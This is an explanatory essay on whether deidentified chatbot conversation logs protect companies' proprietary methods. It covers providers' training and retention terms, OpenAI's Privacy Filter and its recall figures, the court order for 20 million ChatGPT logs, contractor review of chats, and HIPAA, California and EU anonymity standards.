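# Whether deidentified chat logs protect proprietary methods

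## How conversations become training data, and what deidentification is asked to protect

Deidentification means removing or masking the details in a record that point to a person. Hospitals and statistics offices have done it for decades so that researchers could use patient files and census returns. The companies that run AI chatbots (the providers) now do it to conversations. They keep what people type, remove identifiers (details that are each enough to single out one person, such as a name or email address), and use some of the rest to train later models.

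People type more than facts about themselves, though. An engineer who wants help with a script may have to explain how her company decides that a machine is about to fail. A mathematician may paste in half of an unpublished proof. A proprietary method is a way of doing or solving something that its holder keeps confidential for advantage, and removing the engineer's name may do nothing to keep her company's method confidential. Whether deidentification protects such methods became a public question in 2026, during a dispute over OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it "cannot rule out" that deidentified data from two outside mathematicians' use of its products had helped its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

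### What a chat log contains

A chat log is the provider's stored record of a conversation. It contains the user's prompts, meaning whatever the user types or says, and the model's replies. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI also collects uploaded files, images, audio and video, along with data from other services the user has connected to the chatbot. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists much the same data for its chatbot Gemini, and adds web pages and screens the user shares and the "thinking steps" the model produced while working out an answer. So an engineer who types two lines and attaches a forty-page test report has put the whole report in the log.

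These policies have no separate category for users' corrections, because the software handles them like any other prompt. Corrections may well be the most revealing part of a log. When the chatbot gets something wrong, the user explains what it missed, and people tend to explain most carefully where they know something the chatbot does not.

Along with the conversation, OpenAI collects the user's name, date of birth, contact details and payment details, and automatically records the IP address, device type, country and time of each request. Most of this account data is stored in its own fields, so a program can drop it without reading the conversation, but a name in a pasted email is harder to remove because it is part of the conversation text.

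### From storage to training

The provider first stores a conversation under the user's account, and automated systems check it for abuse. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if the company's systems flag a chat with its chatbot Claude as a breach of the usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the scores those systems assigned for up to seven.

People also read some of the chats. At Google, reviewers judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, which the company uses to improve later answers. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside contractor. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, along with related data such as language and device type, even if the user deletes the original. Google also warns users not to enter confidential material that they wouldn't want a reviewer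 to read or the company to learn from. This leaves users, rather than any later clean-up, responsible for protecting a method.

The fullest public account of how conversations are used to train a model is *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators. The regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in two phases. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next piece of text by processing trillions of words, over 99 per cent of them from public sources. OpenAI used conversations in the second phase, fine-tuning, which refines a model's behaviour on particular tasks. It took a subset of chats, excluded those of users who had opted out, unlinked the rest from their accounts and filtered the text to remove personal identifiers. PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules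 broken from the start* reports that contractors then reviewed the chats under instructions to exclude personal content. Human trainers also wrote ideal answers and ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt. Training on those rankings adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to favour the kind of reply the trainers preferred.

The regulators could not verify much of this themselves because OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security and confidentiality. Their account therefore rests on written submissions and interviews with staff. OpenAI has since retired both models. It told the regulators that its own filter has replaced another company's tool, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The number of conversations that end up in a model is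 unknown. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gave the company no points for disclosing which usage data went into its o3 and o4-mini models, because it had disclosed nothing.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* commits the company only to "reduce" the amount of personal information in its training sets. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that removing all of it was neither feasible nor desirable, since a model has to learn how such information fits into a sentence. OpenAI said it cannot currently make a model unlearn a particular person's information, so when someone asks for deletion, it blocks that person's verified details from the model's output and filters them out of future training.

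### What the providers' terms allow

Whether a conversation enters this path depends mainly on who pays for the account. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable* gives the default for personal ChatGPT accounts. For organisations, the main pages are Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's (2026) guide for customers of Workspace, its office software. The API in the table is the interface that a customer's own software uses to call a model.

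| Account | Does the provider train on the content? | How long does it keep the content? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then normally up to 30 days |
| Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro, Max | If the user's setting allows it | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years in deidentified form if the user allows training |
| Google: personal Gemini accounts | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for reviewed chats; 72 hours with the setting off |
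| OpenAI: ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, API | No, unless the organisation opts in | Depends on the customer agreement |
| Anthropic: Claude for Work, API | No, unless the customer opts in or a user sends feedback | Up to 5 years for a conversation sent as feedback |
| Google: Gemini app with Workspace | No, unless the customer gives permission | 3, 18 or 36 months, as administrators choose |

When a user opts out, OpenAI promises only to keep new conversations out of training. Anthropic also excludes earlier chats from future training, but it does not remove them from models it has already trained or is training at the time. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) required users to choose a setting if they wanted to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025.

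For a method, the clauses about deletion matter more than the defaults. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already deidentified them and separated them from the account because the user allowed training. The deidentified copy can outlive the original, probably because the company may have no way to tell whose it was once the link is gone. OpenAI promises not to reidentify such data unless the law requires it, but reserves the right to share deidentified data with third parties, for instance to help improve its services. Anthropic may also keep deidentified data longer than its usual periods for research or statistics. At Google, no Gemini setting controls whether the company turns a user's chats into anonymised data to improve its services. All three companies have more freedom to keep or use the text once it no longer identifies the user.

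An OpenAI user who has opted out of training may still send an entire conversation into training by pressing the thumbs-up button. The button works the same way for Anthropic's business customers unless an administrator has disabled it, but Anthropic removes the user and customer IDs before it uses the conversation. Google keeps feedback from Workspace customers for up to 18 months but does not train the models behind Workspace on it. Chats on Claude's consumer plans that Anthropic has flagged for safety review may also go into training after an opt-out, according to *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, an interpretation by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

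Organisations can also volunteer their data. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a scheme in which a company shares its sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic can store them for up to two years. The setting applies to every member of the organisation, so an administrator can opt in colleagues who may never have heard of it. OpenAI tells developers that API customers can also share inputs and outputs for training, either project by project or for the whole organisation.

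Besides the content of conversations, providers collect metadata, such as when a conversation took place and which features the user tried. They do this even for business customers whose content they don't train on. OpenAI says it uses metadata to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises the usage data it collects. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that neither company trains on metadata, but that it is hard to find out exactly what the metadata contains. A count of how many customers uploaded a spreadsheet in October reveals nothing about their methods of calculation. A ranking of the topics customers ask about is less clear-cut, because a person or program has to read the content to produce it.

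Companies also worry about AI providers storing their data, even without training on it. In June 2026 Anthropic changed the rules for Fable, its flagship model, so that it can retain customers' data. It says it does this only to check for misuse. Tom's Hardware reports that some large customers now demand assurances about their data or limit which models their employees may use. Anthropic had previously deleted API inputs and outputs after seven days, according to *Does Claude train on your data?*, a page on BAA Atlas, a site that tracks such terms. OpenAI keeps API data for about 30 days to monitor for abuse, and keeps none for some eligible customers, according to the site's *Does ChatGPT train on your data?*

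### A pump maker's rule

Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps employs 200 engineers, each with 30 stored chats, for a total of 6,000. Together, the chats contain the engineers' names, a customer's name, a pump's serial number and a rule for predicting a bearing failure three weeks ahead. The rule uses the pump's vibration, its temperature and the time since its last seal change. Competitors do not have the rule, and the company wants to keep it secret.

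Suppose an engineer pastes maintenance records into her own ChatGPT Plus account and asks for a script to flag pumps at risk. The script ignores the seal, so she replies that the vibration reading means little without the date of the last seal change, and explains how her company weighs the two. If she has not changed the default setting, OpenAI may train on that message after unlinking it from her account and filtering the text. A colleague gets a working script through the company's Claude for Work account, where Anthropic does not train on conversations by default. If he presses the thumbs-up button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

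There are two separate things in these chats that somebody might want to hide. One is who wrote the text. The other is what a reader can learn from it. A chat in which an engineer describes an illness could hurt her if it carried her name, and it would teach a competitor nothing. Her message about the seal is nearly the reverse: it says little about her, and a competitor could use it just as well unsigned. (The customer's name and the serial number fall somewhere between. They are not part of the rule and they do not name an engineer, but a reader who knows the industry might work back from them to the pump maker.)

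Providers describe their filters as protecting the writer's privacy. OpenAI's *Consumer privacy* says the company's models "are built to learn about the world, not about private individuals". That is reassuring about privacy, but it doesn't exclude technical knowledge, such as how bearings fail, because that is knowledge about the world.

### The argument in four premises

The case that deidentification does not protect a method runs as follows.

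1. Deidentification removes only what points to a person. A filter looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and the like, and a relation between vibration and seal age is none of these.
2. It is possible to state a method in full without pointing to anyone. The pump maker's rule needs three measurements and a forecast. It does not need an engineer, a customer or a serial number.
3. Someone who can profit from the method, or a model, can learn it from what is left. The person might be a reviewer or a researcher at the provider. The model might pick the rule up in training and later offer it to another pump maker who asks about bearings.
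4. The law gives the method's owner little help afterwards. By the time the pump maker notices a rival giving the same three-week warning, it cannot call the rule back, and it has poor prospects in court.

If all four premises are true, a provider could keep every promise it makes about personal data and the pump maker could still permanently lose its rule. Premises 1 to 3 are enough to support the claim about deidentification. Premise 4 is needed only to answer the objection that a leak matters less if the owner can sue.

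## How a conversation is deidentified, and what is left in it

The first premise above was that deidentification removes only what points to a person. Outsiders long had to rely on providers' own accounts of what their filters remove, but in April 2026 OpenAI publicly released Privacy Filter, a small downloadable language model that finds personal details in text. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work, so the released one probably gives a fair idea of what the company looks for.

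To deidentify a conversation, the provider has to unlink the text from the account, find the identifiers that remain in the text, remove or disguise them, and measure how many it missed. A filter does only some of these steps.

### Unlinking and finding

A program unlinks a conversation from its user by copying the text without the name, email address and user ID stored alongside it, or by replacing the user ID with a random code. If the provider keeps a separate table that matches codes to accounts, it can trace the conversation back to the account. Privacy lawyers call this reversible replacement pseudonymisation.

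Finding identifiers inside the text is harder. The simplest tool is a pattern rule, which describes the format of an identifier. An email address has an @ between two strings of characters, and a card number has a limited range of lengths and a check digit that a program can verify. No pattern covers people's names, so engineers use named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled sentences tags the words that name a person, a place or an organisation. Microsoft's Presidio, an open-source toolkit, uses both methods and raises its confidence in a match when a related word such as "phone" appears nearby.

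Privacy Filter uses a language model for the whole task. OpenAI's engineers took a model trained to predict text and replaced its last layer with one that labels every token (a word or piece of a word), according to the filter's model card, the technical description published with a model (OpenAI, 2026). One of the 33 possible labels is "background", for text to leave alone. The other 32 cover eight kinds of personal detail, with four labels each to mark a token as the beginning, middle or end of a detail, or as the whole of it. A decoder then picks the most probable sequence of labels that makes sense, so that no detail ends before it begins. Whoever runs the filter can adjust the decoder to catch more personal details, but it will then also remove more text by mistake.

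The eight kinds are private persons' names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and "secrets". OpenAI defines a secret as an "API key, password, or other credential". None of the eight covers a procedure or a formula.

### Removing and measuring

The provider can delete a detail, which sometimes leaves a sentence nobody can follow, or mask it with a label such as PERSON. It can also substitute an invented name, which keeps the text natural and makes any real name the filter missed hard to tell from the invented ones. Finally, it can generalise a detail, for example by changing "4 March 2026" to "early 2026".

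The provider generalises only what the filter has marked, and a filter for personal details isn't designed to mark a figure like "200 days" in a rule. Replacing that figure with "a few months" could in principle make the method less useful to a competitor.

To measure the errors, testers take text in which the identifiers already have labels, run the filter and compare. Two figures matter:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real identifiers that the filter caught.
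- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its catches that were real identifiers.

TP stands for true positives (correct catches), FN for false negatives (misses) and FP for false positives (harmless words that the filter flagged). Low recall exposes people, while low precision mostly makes the text less useful. Neither figure measures harmful material that the testers did not count as an identifier, so a filter could score 100 per cent on both and still leave the pump maker's whole rule in place.

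### The pump maker's chat, before and after

In the message below, the engineer corrects the chatbot's script. The names and figures are invented. The right-hand column is an illustration based on Privacy Filter's published labels and examples, not output from a run.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Ellen Marsh here, from the reliability team. | PERSON here, from the reliability team. |
| Pump 7731-0482-19 at Calder Water had its seal changed on 4 March 2026, and the vibration reading means little without that date. | Pump ACCOUNT NUMBER at Calder Water had its seal changed on DATE, and the vibration reading means little without that date. |
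| We flag a bearing when vibration is 30% above its level at the last seal change, the housing has run 8 °C hot for five days and the seal is over 200 days old. | We flag a bearing when vibration is 30% above its level at the last seal change, the housing has run 8 °C hot for five days and the seal is over 200 days old. |
| That gives us three weeks' warning. | That gives us three weeks' warning. |
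| Call me on 555 0142 if the new script fails. | Call me on PHONE if the new script fails. |

The deidentified text no longer identifies the engineer, but it keeps the whole rule, including its thresholds. It also still names the customer, Calder Water, because none of the filter's eight labels covers organisations. The model card lists the masking of public entities among the filter's possible errors.

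It is less certain whether the filter would remove the serial number and the date. On a strict reading of the definitions, it would keep both, since neither identifies a private person. But in the sample email OpenAI published, the filter masks the date of a product launch and the number of a project file. So a filter of this kind may remove some business details because they look like personal ones. This hardly helps the pump maker, because a competitor has no use for the date on which one pump got a new seal, and the rule works for any date.

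The model is working as designed. OpenAI says the training policy prioritizes personal identifiers, "often preserving context that is not strongly person-linked by design". It suggests that users who want different behavior fine-tune the model.

### How many identifiers get through

Even for names and numbers, a good filter can leave identifiers in many chats. Suppose it catches 98 per cent of identifiers and a chat contains ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that it removes all ten is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent, so nearly one chat in five keeps at least one identifier. If each of the pump maker's 6,000 chats contained ten identifiers, the filter would miss about 1,200 of the 60,000, spread over about 1,100 chats.

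Privacy Filter had a recall of 98.0 per cent and a precision of 94.0 per cent on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic text in several languages ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information). It did worse on other material. The table applies the same arithmetic to three of the recall figures in the model card.

| Test material | Recall | Chance that all ten identifiers go | Chats with a miss, out of 6,000 |
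|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 98.0% | 82% | about 1,100 |
| Synthetic legal questions and medical consultations | 79.5% | 10% | about 5,400 |
| Identifiers with no clue to what they are | 58.4% | 0.5% | about 5,970 |

The legal and medical collection is a somewhat unfair test of the filter because it contains unusual kinds of account number. After the engineers trained the filter on a tenth of the collection's training material, recall rose to 96.0 per cent. A filter fine-tuned on a provider's own chats may therefore do much better than the released version.

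The third test is deliberately extreme, because each example is a bare identifier, such as a phone number with no words around it. The filter found only 21 per cent of addresses in that form. When an explanatory phrase came just before the identifier, overall recall was 86 per cent. (Elsewhere in the model card, OpenAI gives 95.6 per cent for what looks like the same English test, with the same number of examples, and does not explain the difference.) Real chats fall between a bare number and a tidy sentence. People paste columns of figures from spreadsheets, where the heading that explains a number may be hundreds of rows away.

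Two of the table's assumptions are questionable. It treats all the recall figures as shares of whole identifiers, but the first two measure the share of tokens caught, so a phone number with its last digits still showing counts as mostly caught. It also treats errors within a chat as independent, which is unlikely, since a filter that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it each time it appears. If errors cluster this way, more chats are clean, but the rest keep more identifiers. In the extreme case, 98 per cent of chats would be clean and 2 per cent would keep all ten identifiers, with the total number of misses still at 1,200.

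Identifiers also turn up in places that are easy to overlook. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025), a collection of students' conversations with ChatGPT from a course on artificial intelligence, describes a review of 12 randomly sampled conversations per course topic to see what needed removing. The main leak was in pasted error messages and terminal output, which sometimes contained a folder name or an account name on GitHub, the code-sharing site. An engineer who pastes a failed script into a chat can reveal her company's name in the same way.

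Privacy Filter also misses some details that a user has disguised or defined earlier. When testers put odd spaces inside identifiers, recall was 63 per cent. In another test, the user said that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number later. The filter missed the number more often when the two passages were further apart.

A missed identifier makes the exposed rule a bigger problem for the pump maker, because a competitor who sees the maker's name also knows that the rule comes from a company whose pumps last.

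### Twenty million logs in court

The largest known test of deidentified chats came from a lawsuit. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT logs to measure how often the chatbot reproduces their articles. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. The logs are often longer than 5,000 words, and OpenAI estimated that deidentifying 20 million would take about twelve weeks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI (2025) told the court in mid-November that the work was "technically complicated" and would take until the end of the month.

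By then the two sides were disputing how much of the sample the publishers would get. The publishers wanted all 20 million chats, while OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only those related to the publishers' work. The publishers' own estimate was that these made up between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 chats.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the publishers in an order dated 7 November 2025 and issued three days later. On 3 December she refused to reconsider, and the next day she extended the order to a second group of plaintiffs, in a class action. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

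Wang held that even chats unrelated to the news could be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what else people do with ChatGPT. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that she considered three safeguards sufficient to protect users' privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the deidentification, and a protective order that restricts what the parties may do with evidence. She also pointed to a California case in which music publishers obtained a sample of five million records from Anthropic. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily.

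OpenAI relied on an earlier wiretap ruling in which an appeals court stopped the disclosure of thousands of private phone calls. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* reports that Stein found the comparison weak because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications". His review was limited. A district judge sets aside this kind of order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, and Stein concluded that Wang's rulings were neither, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

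The most useful document for the pump maker is the memorandum OpenAI filed on 10 December. Citing two sworn declarations by its witnesses, OpenAI (2025) told the court that its process "is not designed to scrub information that is private but not directly identifying", such as confidential source code and proprietary trading strategies. A trading strategy is a proprietary method in the same sense as the bearing rule, so a provider's own statement supports the first premise.

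OpenAI was trying to keep the logs, so it had a motive to stress the limits of its process. But its witnesses spoke under oath, and OpenAI says nobody rebutted them. The statement also fits the labels of the filter OpenAI released four months later.

OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard. The court had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models, which the newspaper said were covered by reporters' privilege. OpenAI argued that if non-identifying material can be too sensitive to disclose when journalists typed it, the same should be true when it was typed by people who have no part in the case.

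Critics outside the court mostly attacked the deidentification for failing to protect users' identities. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* dismissed both the protective order and the deidentification as "nonsense", on the ground that people can trace much supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. But even if nobody could trace a single log, the trading strategies would still be in the files.

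Once a chat is in the sample, the protective order is the only one of Wang's safeguards that does much to protect a method. It limits what readers may do with what they learn, but it does not stop them from reading the chat. The sample's small size also helps, because it includes fewer than one conversation in 500 (20 million out of tens of billions). OpenAI's proposed search would incidentally have protected methods far better, because a chat about bearings contains no newspaper text and would not have been handed over. Wang rejected that proposal, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

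### Project Lily

In court, the readers of the logs are lawyers and experts bound by a judge's order. OpenAI also has people read filtered chats as a matter of routine. In September 2026 Cox, in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), reported for the news site 404 Media that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox had seen internal documents and real prompts. (Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, spells the name "Lilly".)

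The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information beforehand. It acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that this happens especially in shorter sessions, as the tests above would suggest, because a short chat gives a filter less context.

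OpenAI also adds a summary of the user's "memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps about a person between conversations, and reviewers can see it above the prompt. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. Details like these are quasi-identifiers, which may point to one person when combined, even if each is harmless alone. A summary for the pump engineer might mention maintenance scripts, industrial pumps and a particular town, and a reader who knows the industry could guess the company from that. A later section covers how well language models make such guesses.

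The contractors have little reason to study a method. They check whether a reply answers the question and whether it is condescending, sycophantic or full of emojis, and Tech Times UK reports that they do not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. But a reviewer who knew about pumps could read the engineer's whole explanation. OpenAI's policy subjects such access to confidentiality requirements, so the pump maker would be relying on the contractor, rather than the filter, to keep its method secret.

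Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review. According to Constantin, it does this for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and it removes account identifiers before the review.

Within days of the first report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, and that "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A company that lost a proprietary method this way would have a different complaint, because it wouldn't matter to the company whether the reviewer knew who had typed the method.

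### Could a filter remove methods as well?

OpenMed's *privacy-filter-nemotron* is a version of Privacy Filter retrained to recognise 55 kinds of detail instead of eight. All 55 are kinds of personal information, such as first names and medical record numbers. The software would accept a label called "method" just as readily, but somebody would first have to collect thousands of examples and mark the methods in them.

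A phone number is recognisable wherever it appears. The sentence about vibration and seal age is proprietary only if competitors don't already know what it says and the company is trying to keep it secret, and neither fact is in the sentence. Two engineers at different companies could type the same words, one from a public handbook and the other from a confidential manual. Someone labelling training examples couldn't tell the two apart and would have to guess, and a model trained on those labels would reproduce the guesses.

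Reviewers can disagree even about which details are personal. While checking the PII-Masking-300k results, OpenAI had a language model review the items that were labelled personal in the test but that the filter had left alone. The model agreed with human reviewers only 85 per cent of the time, and OpenAI dropped the correction based on its verdicts. Reviewers would surely disagree more about what counts as a proprietary method.

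Passwords and keys are the closest thing to business secrets that the filter already handles, but they are much easier to spot than business secrets because they tend to be random strings in predictable places. In a collection of program code, the filter caught 96.5 per cent of the password and key tokens, but a quarter of what it flagged was neither a password nor a key.

A filter could use novelty to identify proprietary methods. A language model is trained on most of what is public, so a filter built on one might flag any technical claim that doesn't resemble the model's training data. This would probably catch the bearing rule, but it would also catch mistakes, guesses and facts about one particular factory, most of which are worthless to a competitor. It would miss a secret rule that sounds like textbook advice.

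Privacy Filter masks spans, which are unbroken stretches of text, but a method can be spread across several messages. The engineer might mention the seal in one message, give the temperature limit six messages later, and confirm the forecast by writing "yes, three weeks". Together these details reveal the method, but each looks harmless by itself, which makes it hard to decide which words to remove. The "marigold" test suggests that the current filter would handle such cases poorly even with the right labels.

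A provider could avoid most of these difficulties by dropping every chat that looks like technical work for an employer, instead of cutting the methods out of each chat. Classifiers already sort ChatGPT conversations by type, and OpenAI proposed using them in the New York case so that the parties could study usage without reading the text. A classifier would only have to identify the kind of conversation, not the secret claim in it. So a provider could build a process for which the first premise is false. But to protect somebody else's secret, it would lose the conversations in which experts correct the model, which are likely to be some of the most valuable for training.

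In January 2026, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs as training data, after deleting proprietary and personal information with the help of a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing", according to *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs*. This has an advantage over filtering stored logs, because the contractor did the job and may know which parts the employer kept confidential. The pump maker's engineer has the same knowledge and can use it to rewrite her prompt before she sends it, but the provider has to filter the message afterwards without that knowledge.

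## What counts as anonymous, in law and in mathematics

A provider can stop filtering once the text meets the standard it follows. Some standards are legal and others mathematical, and a conversation can meet one and fail another. The choice matters because privacy law regulates data that identifies a person and mostly leaves other data alone. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) calls the purpose of deidentification "legal rather than technical". The pump maker wants at least one of these standards to require providers to hide its bearing rule.

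### Two American definitions

HIPAA, the US health privacy law of 1996, applies to hospitals, health insurers and the firms that handle patient data for them. It would not cover a chat about pumps, but its definition of deidentified data is unusually exact. According to the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a hospital can deidentify patient data in either of two ways.

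Under the "safe harbor" route, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, device serial numbers, most places smaller than a state and all parts of a date except the year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under the "expert determination" route, a specialist in statistical methods must conclude that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even with other reasonably available information. The specialist must also document the analysis. HHS, the US health department, warns that some risk remains after either route, and says that the Privacy Rule, the part of HIPAA that governs patient data, then no longer restricts what the hospital does with the data.

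The safe harbor list also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, household members and employers. So a hospital would have to remove the pump maker's name from an engineer's medical file, but only because the name might help identify the engineer. The last item on the list is any other "unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", and a lawyer might argue that a rule only one firm uses is a unique characteristic of an employer. That argument is weak, because a characteristic identifies a firm only to people who know which firm has it, and outsiders don't know which firm uses a secret rule.

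California's consumer privacy law relies more on promises. Since 2023, it has set three conditions for deidentified information, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2022). A business must take reasonable measures to keep the information from being associated with a consumer or household, publicly commit to keeping it deidentified and not trying to reidentify it, and bind recipients by contract to the same restrictions. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, described a similar test in 2012. JD Supra reports that the agency wanted companies to have "a reasonable level of justified confidence" that nobody could link the data to a particular consumer, computer or device.

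OpenAI's promise not to reidentify deidentified chats reads much like California's second condition. If a rival pump maker received those chats, it could use them to build its own bearing alarm without breaking the same promise, because it would not need to find out who Ellen Marsh was.

### The European test

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not apply to anonymous information. Recital 26, a paragraph of its preamble, defines this as information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable natural person, meaning a human being as opposed to a company. To decide whether someone is identifiable, one has to consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, splits this into two questions:

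1. Does the information relate to a natural person?
2. Is that person identified or identifiable?

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treats data as anonymous if the answer to either question is no. The guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, and the final version will replace a 2014 opinion.

The EDPB's standard is stricter than either American one. It considers people identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others and so treat them differently, even without learning their names. For data to be anonymous, the chance of this must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero, given the time, cost and labour involved. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce all three. It gives contracts much less weight than California does, treating a contractual ban on reidentification only as a supplement to technical measures.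 It also tells companies not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people remain identifiable. Chats that count as deidentified under California law may therefore still be personal data under EU law.

The answer to the first question is no for the bearing rule by itself, because the rule is about bearings. Information about an object or a company can still relate to a person through its purpose or effect. The EDPB gives the example of a car's service record used to judge the mechanic's productivity. If the pump maker used its alarms to grade its engineers, the alarm records could become the engineers' personal data, but that would not give the rule behind the alarms any more protection.

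A September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) makes the engineer's message a harder case. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte might receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them.

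The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the ruling, summarises what the judges decided in EDPS v SRB:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not have to examine the content, purpose or effect of each comment.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. If a recipient has no realistic way to find out who wrote a comment, the comment may be anonymous for that recipient and personal for the sender.
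- The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on what the collector can identify, whatever the recipient can do.

The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the ruling also guides interpretation of the GDPR, which has the same definition of personal data.

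When the engineer writes that a vibration reading means little without the date of the last seal change, she is arguably giving an opinion. If so, her message relates to her, and the GDPR applies to it as long as somebody can identify her. Once the provider has unlinked and filtered the text well enough that nobody can, the GDPR stops applying to both her opinion and the rule she explained with it. The provider is therefore freer to use the rule after thorough anonymisation than after careless anonymisation.

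The ruling also means that whether a chat is anonymous can depend on who holds it. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) concludes that anonymity is not a property of the data itself. Under the draft guidelines, though, a contractor processing data for a provider must treat it as personal whenever the provider can still identify the users, even if the contractor cannot. An independent institute that received the same chats for its own research might hold anonymous data.

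In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that, under one amendment, data would not necessarily be personal even if it could be used to identify someone. The member states rejected this in October 2026 and kept the existing definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they still want new wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person counts as identifiable. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

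The GDPR, HIPAA and California's privacy law protect only natural persons. Recital 14 of the GDPR excludes data about companies as such. HIPAA protects the individual whom the health information is about, and California's law defines a "consumer" as a human resident of the state.

The European Commission is specifying how Google's parent company must share search data, including queries, with rival search engines. Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, sent the Commission comments stressing that anonymisation in this context concerns only the personal data of the user who generated the search data. The GDPR still covers other people whose data appears in it. An engineer's query about seal age and bearing failure might be removed because it was rare enough to identify her, but not because it revealed her company's approach to bearings.

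### Singling out, linking and inferring

The 2014 opinion gave regulators three tests of anonymity, usually called singling out, linkability and inference. The EDPB's draft keeps them in revised form. Data that passes all three is anonymous. If it fails any of them, it needs further analysis to determine whether it is anonymous.

- Singling out, now "No Record Isolation": the data must not contain a unique combination of attributes that relates to one individual. A chat of 5,000 words will nearly always fail, since no two people type the same 5,000 words. The provider then has to show that the unique text does not lead to a person.
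- Linkability, now "No Linkage": this test is about matching a record with information about the same person elsewhere. The serial number in the engineer's chat might match a service report that she signed.
- Inference, now "No Inference": nobody should be able to draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the data. A specific conclusion is about one identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it has to be capable of affecting that person's rights or interests, and it must depend on the data rather than follow from general knowledge or facts about the population at large.

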